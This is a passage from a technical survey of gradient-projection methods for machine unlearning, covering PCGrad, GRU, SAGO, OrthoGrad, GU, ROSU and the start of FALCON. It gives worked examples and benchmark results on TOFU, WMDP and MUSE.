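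PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), is a method for training a network on several tasks at once. It treats the tasks equally. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each one to remove the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that conflict does little harm unless one gradient is much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. The step then helps the dominant task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients predict. Unlearning by gradient ascent seems especially prone to this, because its forget gradient doesn't shrink during training.

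Researchers adapted the projection rule to unlearning by replacing the new task's loss with the forget loss and the memory of earlier tasks with the retain set. Orthogonal gradient descent relies on gradients stored earlier, but the retain set is available throughout unlearning, so the program can recompute its gradient at the current weights. A new task may also have little to do with the old ones, or even help with them, whereas a forget loss is often the training loss with its sign reversed, so the gradients conflict more strongly the more the forget text resembles the retain text.

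*Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt with small image generators. It projected the forget gradient at every step, whatever the sign of the inner product. This reduced the share of 1s among generated digits from 34% to 15%, while plain gradient ascent reduced it to 26% and harmed image quality more. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) returned to the continual setting and used projection to stop new removal requests from undoing earlier ones.

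### When to project, and which gradient

Projecting at every step wastes progress when the gradients agree. If the forget gradient in the example were $(1,2)$, the inner product would be $+2$. The unprojected step would lower the retain loss by 0.2 and the forget loss by 0.5, while the projected step would leave the retain loss unchanged and lower the forget loss by only 0.4. Constant projection makes more sense for protecting outputs, as in orthogonal gradient descent, because a change in either direction is unwelcome. However, *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that each protected task leaves a smaller space for learning, and that such methods struggle or fail when the tasks' inputs overlap heavily.

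The choice of gradient matters at least as much. The table uses the original example, with a retain gradient of $(2,0)$, a forget gradient of $(-1,2)$ and a step size of 0.1. The steps differ in length, so the signs in the table are more informative than the exact sizes.

| Gradient used for the step | Direction | Retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient | (−1, 2) | +0.20 | −0.50 |
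| Projected forget gradient | (0, 2) | 0 | −0.40 |
| Retain gradient + forget gradient | (1, 2) | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Retain gradient + projected forget gradient | (2, 2) | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Both projected, then added (PCGrad) | (1.6, 2.8) | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Projected retain gradient | (1.6, 0.8) | −0.32 | 0 |

Projecting only the forget gradient leaves part of the conflict in the combined update, because the unprojected retain gradient on its own raises the forget loss by 0.2. Someone who puts retention first might accept that. PCGrad avoids it by projecting both gradients.

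Projecting only the retain gradient leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) proposed this in *UNO* because they found that Bae and colleagues' version could still ruin a model unless they tuned the step size carefully. In effect, the model keeps training on retained data without reinforcing what it learned from the forget set, so any forgetting must come from the curvature of the losses and the gradual drift of the weights. Forgetting was slow in the *UNO* experiments.

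Mandal and Gottwald's main proposal, UNO, replaces the hard projection with a soft penalty. It minimises

$$L_r + \beta\left(\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert}\right)^2,$$

so training lowers the retain loss while pushing the two gradients towards a right angle. There is no forget loss. With $\beta=0$ the method simply continues training on the retain set. The penalty depends on gradients, so minimising it requires second derivatives, and each step took between 2.5 and 10 times as long as a step with the projected retain gradient.

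But UNO needed far fewer steps. It removed the digit 1 from a small generator in 0.06 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for projection. On a face generator, it brought the share of male faces below the 2% target in 0.5 seconds, while projection hadn't reached the target after more than 10. The advantage almost disappeared on the largest model, a 675-million-weight image generator that had to produce labradors when asked for golden retrievers. UNO took 6.4 seconds and projection took 7.6, while an existing concept-erasure method took 2.0. UNO didn't make the gradients fully perpendicular there either. After three steps, the penalty was a hundredth the size of the retain loss, and the angle stopped changing.

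These experiments removed whole classes of images, so they provide little evidence about removing facts from a language model. *AGT^AO* (2026) uses a soft penalty in language models and applies it only when the gradients conflict.

### GRU

GRU (Gradient Rectified Unlearning) applies the hard rule to language models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, look for the vector closest to the forget gradient whose inner product with the retain gradient isn't negative. The permitted vectors fill the half of space on one side of the plane perpendicular to $g_r$. If $g_f$ already lies in that half, it is the answer. Otherwise the answer is the nearest point on the plane, which gives

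$$\tilde g_f = g_f + \frac{\max(-g_f\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

This is A-GEM's formula with the forget gradient in place of the new task's gradient. At each step, GRU draws a small batch of text from each set and computes both gradients, treating all the model's weights as one vector. Because a small batch gives a noisy retain gradient, GRU averages it with those from earlier steps. It then projects the forget gradient if the two conflict, shortens the result if its length exceeds a limit $\tau$, and updates the weights. The forget loss can be any loss with a gradient, including an activation loss such as FALCON's.

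Wang and colleagues added GRU to five existing methods. The table shows the results of making Llama-2-7B forget 10 of the TOFU authors. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value, so zero is ideal. Utility combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. The model's utility was 0.63 before unlearning, and a retrained model scored 0.60.

| Method | Forget quality, without → with GRU | Utility, without → with GRU |
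|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −16.9 → −3.5 | 0 → 0.52 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | −7.8 → −5.1 | 0.44 → 0.57 |
| NPO | −10.9 → −9.4 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| Gradient difference | −13.5 → −12.4 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| NPO with a retain loss | −11.9 → −8.2 | 0.53 → 0.57 |

Restricting forgetting improved forget quality, which is possible because the score measures resemblance to a retrained model, and a wrecked model doesn't resemble one. Even the best result in the table has a p-value below 0.05, so the test still distinguished the edited model from a retrained one.

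GRU helped gradient difference the least, probably because that method's gradient already includes the retain gradient, so the two conflict less often. Adding GRU changed nothing at some settings of the moving average.

The projection, rather than the limit on length, preserved the model's utility. Gradient ascent with the limit alone still ended with a utility of zero. But the limit can make the results misleading. With $\tau=0.001$, utility stayed at 0.63 even though the model had hardly forgotten anything. Its forget quality was −29.7, close to the original model's −32.1.

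The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller. On WMDP, every method brought biology accuracy to between 25% and 27%, with or without GRU. GRU raised MMLU accuracy from 30% to 37% for NPO and from 47% to 50% for NPO with a retain loss. Zephyr-7B scored about 58% before unlearning, so much of the damage remained even with the projection. On MUSE, the best retained-knowledge score rose from 23.6 to 30.8.

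### SAGO

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, treat retention as the main task and forgetting as an auxiliary one, allowed only where it does no harm. One of the two methods they tested projects the forget gradient separately within each module and then adds the retain gradient, so a conflict in one module doesn't alter the update in another. In effect, each module gets its own loss weight $\alpha$.

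The other method, SAGO (Sign-Align Gradient Optimization), decides separately for each weight. With equal task weights, entry $i$ of the combined gradient is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_{f,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}\ge 0,\\ g_{r,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}<0. \end{cases}$$

SAGO compares the two gradients entry by entry, using the forget gradient's entry where the signs agree and the retain gradient's where they differ. Suppose the retain gradient is $g_r=(1,1)$ and the forget gradient is $g_f=(-4,2)$. Projecting $g_f$ perpendicular to $g_r$ gives $(-3,3)$, and adding $g_r$ gives $(-2,4)$, whose first entry still opposes the retain gradient. SAGO gives $(1,2)$ instead. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the retain loss by $3\eta$ with SAGO and $2\eta$ with projection, but projection also lowers the forget loss by $16\eta$, while SAGO leaves it unchanged. A small enough SAGO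 step won't raise the retain loss, but it may not produce any forgetting.

Xiao and colleagues also state that SAGO's direction is always closer to the retain gradient than the projected one, but this isn't true in general. With $g_r=(1,10)$ and $g_f=(-2,0.1)$, SAGO produces $(1,0.1)$, whose cosine similarity with $g_r$ is 0.20, compared with 0.98 for projection. SAGO discards the retain gradient wherever the signs agree, which in this example removes its much larger second component. In training, the claim held on average, with a cosine of 0.57 for SAGO and 0.52 for projection over 100 steps.

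The researchers combined both methods with three forget losses: gradient ascent, NPO, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. They tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP and Llama-3-8B on RWKU, where they trained the model to forget 50 famous people at once. The neighbour scores cover people and things related to those 50. "Projection" here means the module-by-module version.

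| Method | WMDP biology ↓ | MMLU ↑ | RWKU targets ↓ | RWKU neighbours ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| … with projection | 24.5 | 53.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| … with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO + retain loss | 30.5 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| … with projection | 32.9 | 55.4 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| … with SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 5.4 | 41.7 |
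| SimNPO + retain loss | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| … with projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| … with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

On WMDP, projection accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and SAGO adds about one point of MMLU accuracy. SAGO helps more on RWKU, where it raises the neighbour score by 13 points for two of the forget losses, though its best neighbour score is still 28 points below the original model's.

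Projecting the gradient separately for each module also did slightly better than projecting the whole gradient as one vector, which is how GRU does it. With gradient ascent, MMLU accuracy was 53.0% when projecting by module and 51.0% when projecting the whole gradient, and biology accuracy was almost the same.

The comparisons with rival methods are less reliable. Xiao and colleagues report an MMLU accuracy of 42.1% for GRU with NPO and a retain loss, but Wang and colleagues reported 50% for that combination at a similar biology accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' RMU baseline scored 50.1% on MMLU, seven points below Li and colleagues' RMU model, though it also forgot slightly more biology. Differences in tuning can therefore change scores by several times SAGO's lead over projection. Xiao and colleagues chose loss weights between 0.1 and 1, mainly to match how much each method forgot. A larger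 retain weight might have improved the MMLU accuracy of some of the plain weighted sums, which ended near chance.

### Does projection merely weaken forgetting?

One could object that projection protects the retain loss only by forgetting less. It does forget less per step. Farajtabar and colleagues' proof that a projected step still makes progress also gives the amount: the loss falls by about $\eta\lVert\tilde g_f\rVert^2$. As a share of the unprojected step's progress, this is

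$$1-\cos^2\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. At a cosine of $-0.1$ the projected step keeps 99% of the progress, at $-0.5$ it keeps 75%, and at $-0.9$ only 19%. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is left.

Taking a shorter step instead of projecting would reduce forgetting and damage in the same proportion. In the first example, an unprojected step of size 0.08 lowers the forget loss by 0.4, as the projected step does, but still raises the retain loss by 0.16. A slightly longer projected step, of size 0.125, recovers the full 0.5 without raising the retain loss, to first order. Lengthening the step works less well as the conflict grows. At a cosine of $-0.9$, the weights have to move 2.3 times as far to recover the lost progress, and the first-order approximation becomes less accurate with distance.

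A stronger version of the objection is that projecting the whole gradient only picks a loss weight. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad is also equivalent to rescaling the task losses at every step. That seems right, so a well-chosen $\alpha$ at each step could produce any update that projection does. The advantage of projection is that nobody has to guess $\alpha$ in advance or keep it fixed for the whole run.

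Measured conflicts suggest that the loss of progress is often moderate. Xiao and colleagues found average cosines between $-0.35$ and $-0.52$ while removing cybersecurity knowledge. At those averages, projecting the whole gradient would keep between 73% and 88% of the progress. Mandal and Gottwald's two retriever breeds were much harder to separate. Before unlearning, the ordinary training gradients for the two breeds had a cosine of about 0.8. Reversing the sign of the forget loss changes this to about $-0.8$, so projection would keep about 36% of the progress.

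Progress stops when the gradients are exact opposites, as happens under gradient ascent if the forget and retain sets are identical. Yu and colleagues consider exact opposition unlikely in practice because small random batches give noisy gradients, and Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another batch if it occurs. Drawing another batch helps if the opposition was due to chance, but not if the two sets really depend on the same knowledge, since the next batch would conflict in much the same way.

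Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when a step can forget without harming retention. They require the forget loss to fall by at least $Q$ in a step no longer than $R$, without any first-order rise in the retain loss. When the gradients conflict, this is possible exactly when

$$R\,\lVert g_f\rVert \sin\varphi \ \ge\ Q .$$

The left-hand side is the forgetting that a projected step of length $R$ achieves, so no other update of that length can cause more forgetting without damage. With the usual settings of HAMU, the paper's algorithm, and gradients of length 1, $Q$ is half the most forgetting an unrestricted step could achieve. The condition then fails, and HAMU stops, once the cosine drops below about $-0.87$.

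Their experiments link this limit to similarity between the forget and retain sets. On a version of TOFU, adding paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set increased the average conflict by about half. In an image classifier, the conflict also grew during unlearning, and progress slowed. When the images to forget were a random mix of all classes and the researchers switched off the stopping rule, even HAMU damaged performance on the retained images.

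## What does orthogonality guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

A-GEM and GRU project against the average retain gradient, which protects only the average loss on the retain examples. A stricter approach makes each forgetting step perpendicular to the gradients of many individual retain examples. All weighted sums of these gradients form the retain-gradient subspace. A step perpendicular to this subspace leaves the loss on each of those examples unchanged to first order.

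### OrthoGrad

*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) presents OrthoGrad, a method designed for people who have only a small part of a model's training data. Its example is Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI trained on more than five million hours of private recordings. Anyone outside OpenAI who wants to edit Whisper has to use a much smaller public collection as the retain set. Averaging the gradients from a small retain set throws away information, so OrthoGrad uses each example's gradient separately.

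Keeping the loss on each of $N$ retain examples exactly as it was before unlearning imposes $N$ equations on the weights, one per example. If no retain gradient is a linear combination of the others, the solutions form a smooth surface with $N$ fewer dimensions than the weight space. A model with a billion weights and 1,000 retain examples would still have 999,999,000 independent directions to move in. At any point on the surface, the directions along it are those perpendicular to all $N$ gradients. Ideal unlearning would follow the forget gradient along this surface, but that requires every retain gradient at every step and a correction whenever a straight step leaves the curved surface.

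OrthoGrad approximates this with a small batch of retain examples at each step. Subtracting the component along each retain gradient in turn wouldn't work, because the gradients usually aren't perpendicular to one another. Suppose they are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, and the forget gradient is $(2,3,4)$. Removing the component along $(1,0,0)$ leaves $(0,3,4)$. Removing the component along $(1,1,0)$ then gives $(-1.5,1.5,4)$, which again has a component along $(1,0,0)$. OrthoGrad therefore starts with a QR decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length 1 that span the same subspace. It then computes

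$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g_f\cdot q_i)\,q_i .$$

In the example the directions are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the result is $(0,0,4)$.

The update is a weighted average of this projected gradient and the mean retain gradient. OrthoGrad also freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA. Shamsian and colleagues found that both additions helped a lot, so the projection alone doesn't explain their results. They also report that projecting against individual gradients worked better than projecting against the mean. Their tests covered image classifiers and speech recognition but not language models.

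### What GU proves

Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), from Zhou and colleagues, adds a similar projection to existing forget losses for language models, with a proof of what it protects. Let $s$ be an update and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on retain example $i$. To first order, the update changes that loss by $g_i\cdot s$. If $s$ is perpendicular to the subspace spanned by these gradients, every product is zero, so the total loss on any group of retain examples is unchanged to first order. Conversely, if the total is unchanged to first order for every group, including groups of one, then $s$ is perpendicular to each gradient and therefore to the whole subspace.

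Many directions are safe in this sense, and GU takes the one that reduces the forget loss fastest. The forget gradient has a part inside the subspace, $g_\parallel$, and a perpendicular part, $\tilde g_f$. The product $g_\parallel\cdot s$ is zero for any safe step $s$, so to first order the forget loss changes by $\tilde g_f\cdot s$. For a given step length, this change is most negative when $s$ points directly opposite $\tilde g_f$.

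A real step has a definite length, so Zhou and colleagues also bound the damage that the first-order analysis misses. Along a safe direction, the slope of the retain loss starts at zero. If its curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) never exceeds $M$, the slope after a distance $x$ is at most $Mx$. Adding up the slope over a step of length $d$ gives

$$\Delta L_r \le \int_0^d Mx\,dx = \tfrac12 M d^2 .$$

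### Does every example's loss have to stay fixed?

Zhou and colleagues state the result more strongly in their abstract: the retain loss is locally unchanged if and only if the update is perpendicular to the subspace. This is wrong if "the retain loss" means the average over retain examples. Take two retain examples with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a forget gradient of $(-1,1)$. An unprojected step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta(1,-1)$. The first example's loss rises by $\eta$ and the second's falls by $\eta$, so the average stays the same. The two retain gradients span the whole plane, so no nonzero step is perpendicular to both, and GU's projection reduces the step to zero. The proof holds because it requires the loss to stay fixed for every group of retain examples, including each single example.

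The better requirement depends on the retain set. If the set lists particular facts that have to survive, protecting each one makes sense. If it is a sample of general text, the loss on each passage doesn't need to stay exactly the same, and the stricter rule reduces forgetting for little benefit. The stricter rule also forbids steps that would improve a retained example, whereas GEM forbids only steps that would make an earlier task worse.

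GU has an exception meant to allow such improvements, but the published rule seems to have the wrong sign. It keeps part of the forget gradient along a protected direction when the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs along it. With a retain gradient of $(1,0)$ and a forget gradient of $(-1,2)$, the rule would keep some of the $-1$. A step against the resulting gradient then increases the first weight and raises the retain loss. The rule would be correct if training increased the forget loss, but GU's algorithm decreases it.

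In practice, GU also protects less than the theorem describes. It uses gradients of whole batches rather than of each retain example, and keeps up to $k$ directions from them. It projects updates only to the weights in the last few layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix, so the guarantee doesn't cover updates to other weights. The retain gradients come from a loss that measures how far the model's predictions on retained text have moved from the original model's. As with RMU's retain loss, the gradient is zero at the start, so the first update has nothing to project against.

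Using a subspace of several retain directions instead of a single one made almost no difference in a test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.28 without GU and 0.12 with one, eight or 32 directions, and the utility score stayed within 0.01.

### The optimiser can undo the projection

The proofs apply to the direction in which the weights move, which may differ from the gradient given to the optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's update by $\sqrt v$. Suppose the retain gradient is $(1,1)$ and the projected forget gradient is $(1,-1)$. If Adam halves the second coordinate relative to the first, the direction becomes $(1,-0.5)$, whose inner product with the retain gradient is 0.5. A step of size $\eta$ against this direction lowers the retain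 loss by $0.5\eta$. If Adam halved the first coordinate instead, the retain loss would rise by the same amount.

GU's remedy is to allow for Adam's scaling when it projects. For a single retain gradient, with a diagonal matrix $D$ holding the scale factors $1/\sqrt v$, the rule becomes

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_r\cdot Dg_f}{g_r\cdot Dg_r}\,g_r .$$

Suppose the original forget gradient is $(0,-2)$, which ordinary projection turns into $(1,-1)$. With Adam's scale factors of 1 and 0.5, the new rule gives $(2/3,-4/3)$. Adam then rescales this to $(2/3,-2/3)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,1)$.

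Zhou and colleagues, however, use $1/\sqrt v$ when describing an experiment on the choice of geometry but $1/v$ in the algorithm itself. With $1/v$, the same example gives $(0.4,-1.6)$ before Adam and $(0.4,-0.8)$ after it, and the step raises the retain loss by $0.4\eta$, compared with $\eta$ without projection. Neither scaling accounts for Adam's momentum, which mixes in earlier updates that were perpendicular to earlier retain gradients.

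Adjusting the projection for Adam had a modest effect in the experiments. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.39 without GU, 0.21 with ordinary projection and 0.17 with the adjusted version, so ordinary projection accounted for most of the reduction. On the retain set, the corresponding values were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78.

### Curvature

A step perpendicular to the retain gradient can still raise the retain loss if it is long enough. Suppose the retain loss has curvature 10 along a direction in which its slope is zero. A step of length 0.2 then raises it by $\tfrac12\times 10\times 0.2^2 = 0.2$. In the expansion for a general projected step in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), the term proportional to the step size also vanishes, leaving one proportional to its square.

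Shorter steps reduce the increase in retain loss. Ten steps of length 0.02 cover the same distance, and with the same curvature each raises the loss by at most 0.002, or 0.02 in total. But this requires a new retain gradient at every step, because a direction that was safe at the start may stop being safe. In its timing tests, GU refreshed its protected directions only every second step. ONPO, from *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning*, handles removal requests that arrive one after another. It projects each update against stored gradients from earlier requests, which may be well out of date when it uses them.

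Adding a retain step can offset the damage from curvature. If the update combines the projected forget gradient $\tilde g_f$ with the retain gradient $g_r$ at equal weight, Zhou and colleagues' bound guarantees that the retain loss falls whenever

$$\eta < \frac{2\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{M\left(\lVert\tilde g_f\rVert^2+\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)} .$$

With $M=10$, $\lVert\tilde g_f\rVert=3$ and $\lVert g_r\rVert=1$, the limit on the step size is 0.02. If the retain gradient is a tenth as long, the limit falls to about 0.0002. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model already fits the retain set well, as it usually does at the start of unlearning.

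### ROSU

Min-max unlearning temporarily moves the weights in a direction that causes forgetting, computes the retain gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The aim is to preserve retained knowledge at the point that forgetting will lead to. In UAM, an earlier method of this kind, the temporary move follows the forget gradient. If the forget and retain gradients conflict, this move also raises the retain loss, and the retain step must first undo that increase.

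*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the temporary move perpendicular to the retain gradient. Its method, ROSU, removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, then moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ against what remains. It computes the retain gradient at that point and returns to the original weights. The actual update combines a retain step based on that gradient with a forgetting step of separately set length in the projected direction.

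If the retain gradient is $(2,0)$, the forget gradient is $(-1,2)$ and $\rho=0.1$, a UAM-style step lowers the forget loss by 0.22 but raises the retain loss by 0.09. ROSU moves the weights by $(0,-0.1)$, which lowers the forget loss by 0.20 and leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. Curvature can still change the retain loss by up to $\tfrac12M\rho^2$.

Cai and colleagues found that the gradients conflicted in every setting they measured. The conflict was weak when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, but strong both on TOFU and when the classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training images. The table shows the results of random forgetting on three image datasets. Each number is the sum of the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the unlearned model and a retrained model on retained, forgotten and test images, so lower is better.

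| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection against the average retain gradient | 4.08 | 11.80 | 26.57 |
| OrthoGrad | 2.05 | 8.93 | 14.67 |
| GU | 6.47 | 25.86 | 40.73 |
| UAM | 2.43 | 2.54 | 16.35 |
| ROSU | 0.26 | 0.67 | 3.74 |

OrthoGrad did better than projection against the average in all three columns, but worse on all three datasets when the task was to forget a whole class. Protecting individual examples may therefore matter mainly when the forget and retain sets are very similar.

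GU's poor results are probably not due to its subspace. On CIFAR-100, GU correctly classified 96% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 78% for a retrained model. OrthoGrad, which projected against the same kind of subspace, classified 77% correctly. The researchers could adjust OrthoGrad's balance between forgetting and retention, but their version of GU weighted both equally. Their GU also used ordinary projection, without the adjustment for Adam. Both baselines ran without momentum or weight decay, while ROSU used both, so ROSU's lead may be partly due to the training set-up.

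ROSU's advantage was smaller on language models. On TOFU, its combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for RMU, 0.50 for UAM and 0.61 for a retrained model. RMU scored higher on forgetting, with 0.48 to ROSU's 0.38. On WMDP, ROSU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 28.9% on the biology questions and 24.6% on the cyber questions, while its MMLU accuracy fell by about a point to 57.0%. With RMU, accuracy was 31.0% on biology, 27.6% on cyber and 56.6% on MMLU. Cai and colleagues didn't test GU or OrthoGrad on either language benchmark.

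They also tried the perpendicular forgetting steps without the retain steps. If the first-order guarantee held over a whole run, this should have done little harm. On CIFAR-100 with random forgetting, accuracy on retained images was 0.8%, compared with 99.8% for the full method. The WMDP model's MMLU accuracy fell to 25.5%, about chance, and the TOFU model's utility fell to zero. Forgetting a whole CIFAR-100 class did less damage, leaving retained accuracy at 93.5%. Smaller steps might have been less harmful, but the retain steps were essential at the sizes tested.

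Protecting more directions narrowed the gap to the retrained model slightly, but not steadily. On CIFAR-100 with random forgetting, the gap was 0.67 points with the average retain gradient, and 0.31, 0.48 and 0.18 points with two, four and eight individual gradients.

### Small and unrepresentative retain batches

Projection protects only the loss on the batch used to compute the retain gradient. Suppose the gradient over the whole retain set is $(1,0)$, but a small batch gives $(1,0.5)$. Projecting a forget gradient of $(-1,1)$ against the batch gradient gives $(-0.6,1.2)$. To first order, a descent step of size $\eta$ then leaves the batch's loss unchanged but raises the loss on the whole retain set by $0.6\eta$. Without projection, that loss would rise by $\eta$, so projection prevents only 40% of the increase.

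Cai and colleagues derive a general limit. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the batch gradient. Since $g_{\text{batch}}\cdot u=0$,

$$|g_{\text{full}}\cdot u| = |(g_{\text{full}}-g_{\text{batch}})\cdot u| \le \lVert g_{\text{full}}-g_{\text{batch}}\rVert .$$

The harm per unit of distance is therefore at most the error in the batch gradient. In image classifiers, the measured deviation shrank as batches grew from 128 to 8,192 retain examples. During training, smaller batches led to worse retention, especially with random forgetting, where the gradients conflict most.

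Larger batches can't correct for a retain set that leaves out something important. For example, a retain set of encyclopedia articles may contain little computer code, and estimating its gradient more precisely won't protect programming ability. OrthoGrad extracts more directions from the available examples, but it fully protects an unseen example only if that example's gradient lies in the span of those directions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GU needs a representative retain set.

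### When projection leaves nothing

If the forget gradient lies entirely inside the retain-gradient subspace, the projected gradient is zero and forgetting stops. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a real conflict between forgetting and retention, because no safe step could then lower the forget loss to first order. The conflict is real if every retain example's loss must stay fixed, but in the two-example case above, requiring only that the average loss stay fixed would have allowed the whole forgetting step.

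Exact containment, like exact opposition between two gradients, is unlikely in practice. ROSU takes an ordinary retain step if the projected gradient's length is at most one millionth, and the lengths that Cai and colleagues recorded never fell that low. But a short projected gradient can cause problems even when it is well above that threshold. ROSU rescales the projected gradient to a fixed length, so one of length 0.001 produces as long a step as one of length 1. To first order, the shorter one gives a thousandth as much forgetting, with the same possible damage from curvature.

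### GU on language models

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight forget losses on TOFU, using three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set. Extraction strength on the retain set rose in 66 of the 72 combinations. On the forget set, it fell in 38, stayed the same in 13 and rose in 21. GU therefore preserves knowledge more reliably than it improves forgetting. In their profile, GU added at most 3% to the running time.

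Adding GU to SimNPO improved both forgetting and retention. When the one-billion-parameter model had to forget 10% of the authors, GU lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.184 to 0.110 and raised it on the retain set from 0.464 to 0.535. Before unlearning, the scores were 0.706 and 0.648. A model that had never seen the TOFU authors scored 0.059 on the forget set, so some memorised wording probably remained.

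UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions, with the unwanted answers made less likely. GU raised its retain score from 0.263 to 0.689 in the same setting. That is above the 0.648 the model scored before unlearning, so part of the gain probably came from learning the retain set further.

The results on the WMDP cyber questions were less favourable. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 44.5% on them and 58.5% on MMLU. CEU in the table is another forget loss based on the model's output probabilities.

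| Forget loss | WMDP cyber, without → with GU | MMLU, without → with GU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 24.2 → 23.8 | 47.7 → 49.4 |
| NPO | 34.6 → 36.7 | 54.2 → 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 → 41.8 | 56.6 → 56.6 |
| Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) | 24.6 → 38.2 | 25.5 → 55.0 |
| CEU | 24.6 → 24.6 | 26.9 → 26.9 |

SimNPO removed almost no cyber knowledge with or without GU (41.92% and 41.77%). WGA on its own reduced the model to guessing on both tests. Adding GU restored most of the MMLU score, but the model also kept about two thirds of its original margin above chance on the hazardous questions. Gradient difference showed the clearest improvement, though its MMLU accuracy was still nine points below the original model's. RMU removed somewhat less knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point.

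GU also failed to prevent some complete collapses. Adding GU left CEU's MMLU score near chance. On the MUSE task of forgetting the Harry Potter books, gradient difference and CEU both scored zero on questions about retained material, with or without GU.

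## How are activation edits and gradient projection combined?

Projection limits the harm that a forgetting step does, but it couldn't offset the damage from a loss as destructive as CEU. RMU's activation loss does much less damage, so it is better suited to projection. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method of the same name, which edits a single layer, turns the activations of forget text towards a chosen direction, and projects the forget gradient whenever it conflicts with the retain gradient.

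### Choosing the layer

FALCON edits the layer where the activations of forget text and retain text share the least mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $F$ and $R$ are the two sets of activations at one layer, their mutual information is

$$I(F;R) = H(F) + H(R) - H(F,R),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(F,R)$ is the entropy of the two taken together. If $F$ and $R$ are unrelated, the joint entropy equals the sum of the separate ones and the mutual information is zero.

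Entropy depends on the probability density of the activations, which Hu and colleagues estimate from samples. They first reduce the activations to enough principal components to account for 95% of the variance. They then place a smooth bump on every sample and add the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation. Each bump has width $\sigma N^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data, $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of remaining dimensions.

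This estimator works poorly in many dimensions. With 1,000 samples, the bumps are a quarter as wide as the standard deviation in one dimension but 94% as wide in 100, which blurs away most of the structure. A more basic problem is that joint entropy requires pairs of samples, and a virology paper has no natural partner among encyclopedia articles. If the pairing is arbitrary, the two members of each pair are independent, so the true mutual information is zero in every layer and any differences between layers would come from estimation error. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they form the pairs.

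When there are several subjects to forget, the score also includes the mutual information between them, multiplied by a coefficient $\eta$. FALCON picks the layer with the lowest total. If $\eta$ is positive, this favours layers where biology and cybersecurity share less information. Hu and colleagues instead say that the two subjects overlap more in the chosen layer, so a single update can serve both, but that would require a negative $\eta$.

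The gradient measurements support the choice of layer better than the theory does. In Mistral-7B, the cosine between the forget and retain gradients stayed close to zero in layers with low mutual information, but varied widely and was often negative in layers with high mutual information. Across three models, the layers with low mutual information were mostly early ones. This suggested using layer 7, which RMU's developers had already found by trial and error. Measuring the gradients in every layer would be a more direct way to find one with little conflict.

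### The target and the two losses

Like RMU, FALCON starts from a random vector $r$, but it removes some or all of its component along the directions that the activations mostly occupy. It finds these directions, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, by singular value decomposition, which works like principal component analysis without first subtracting the mean. The target is

$$r - w\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r\cdot v_i)\,v_i,$$

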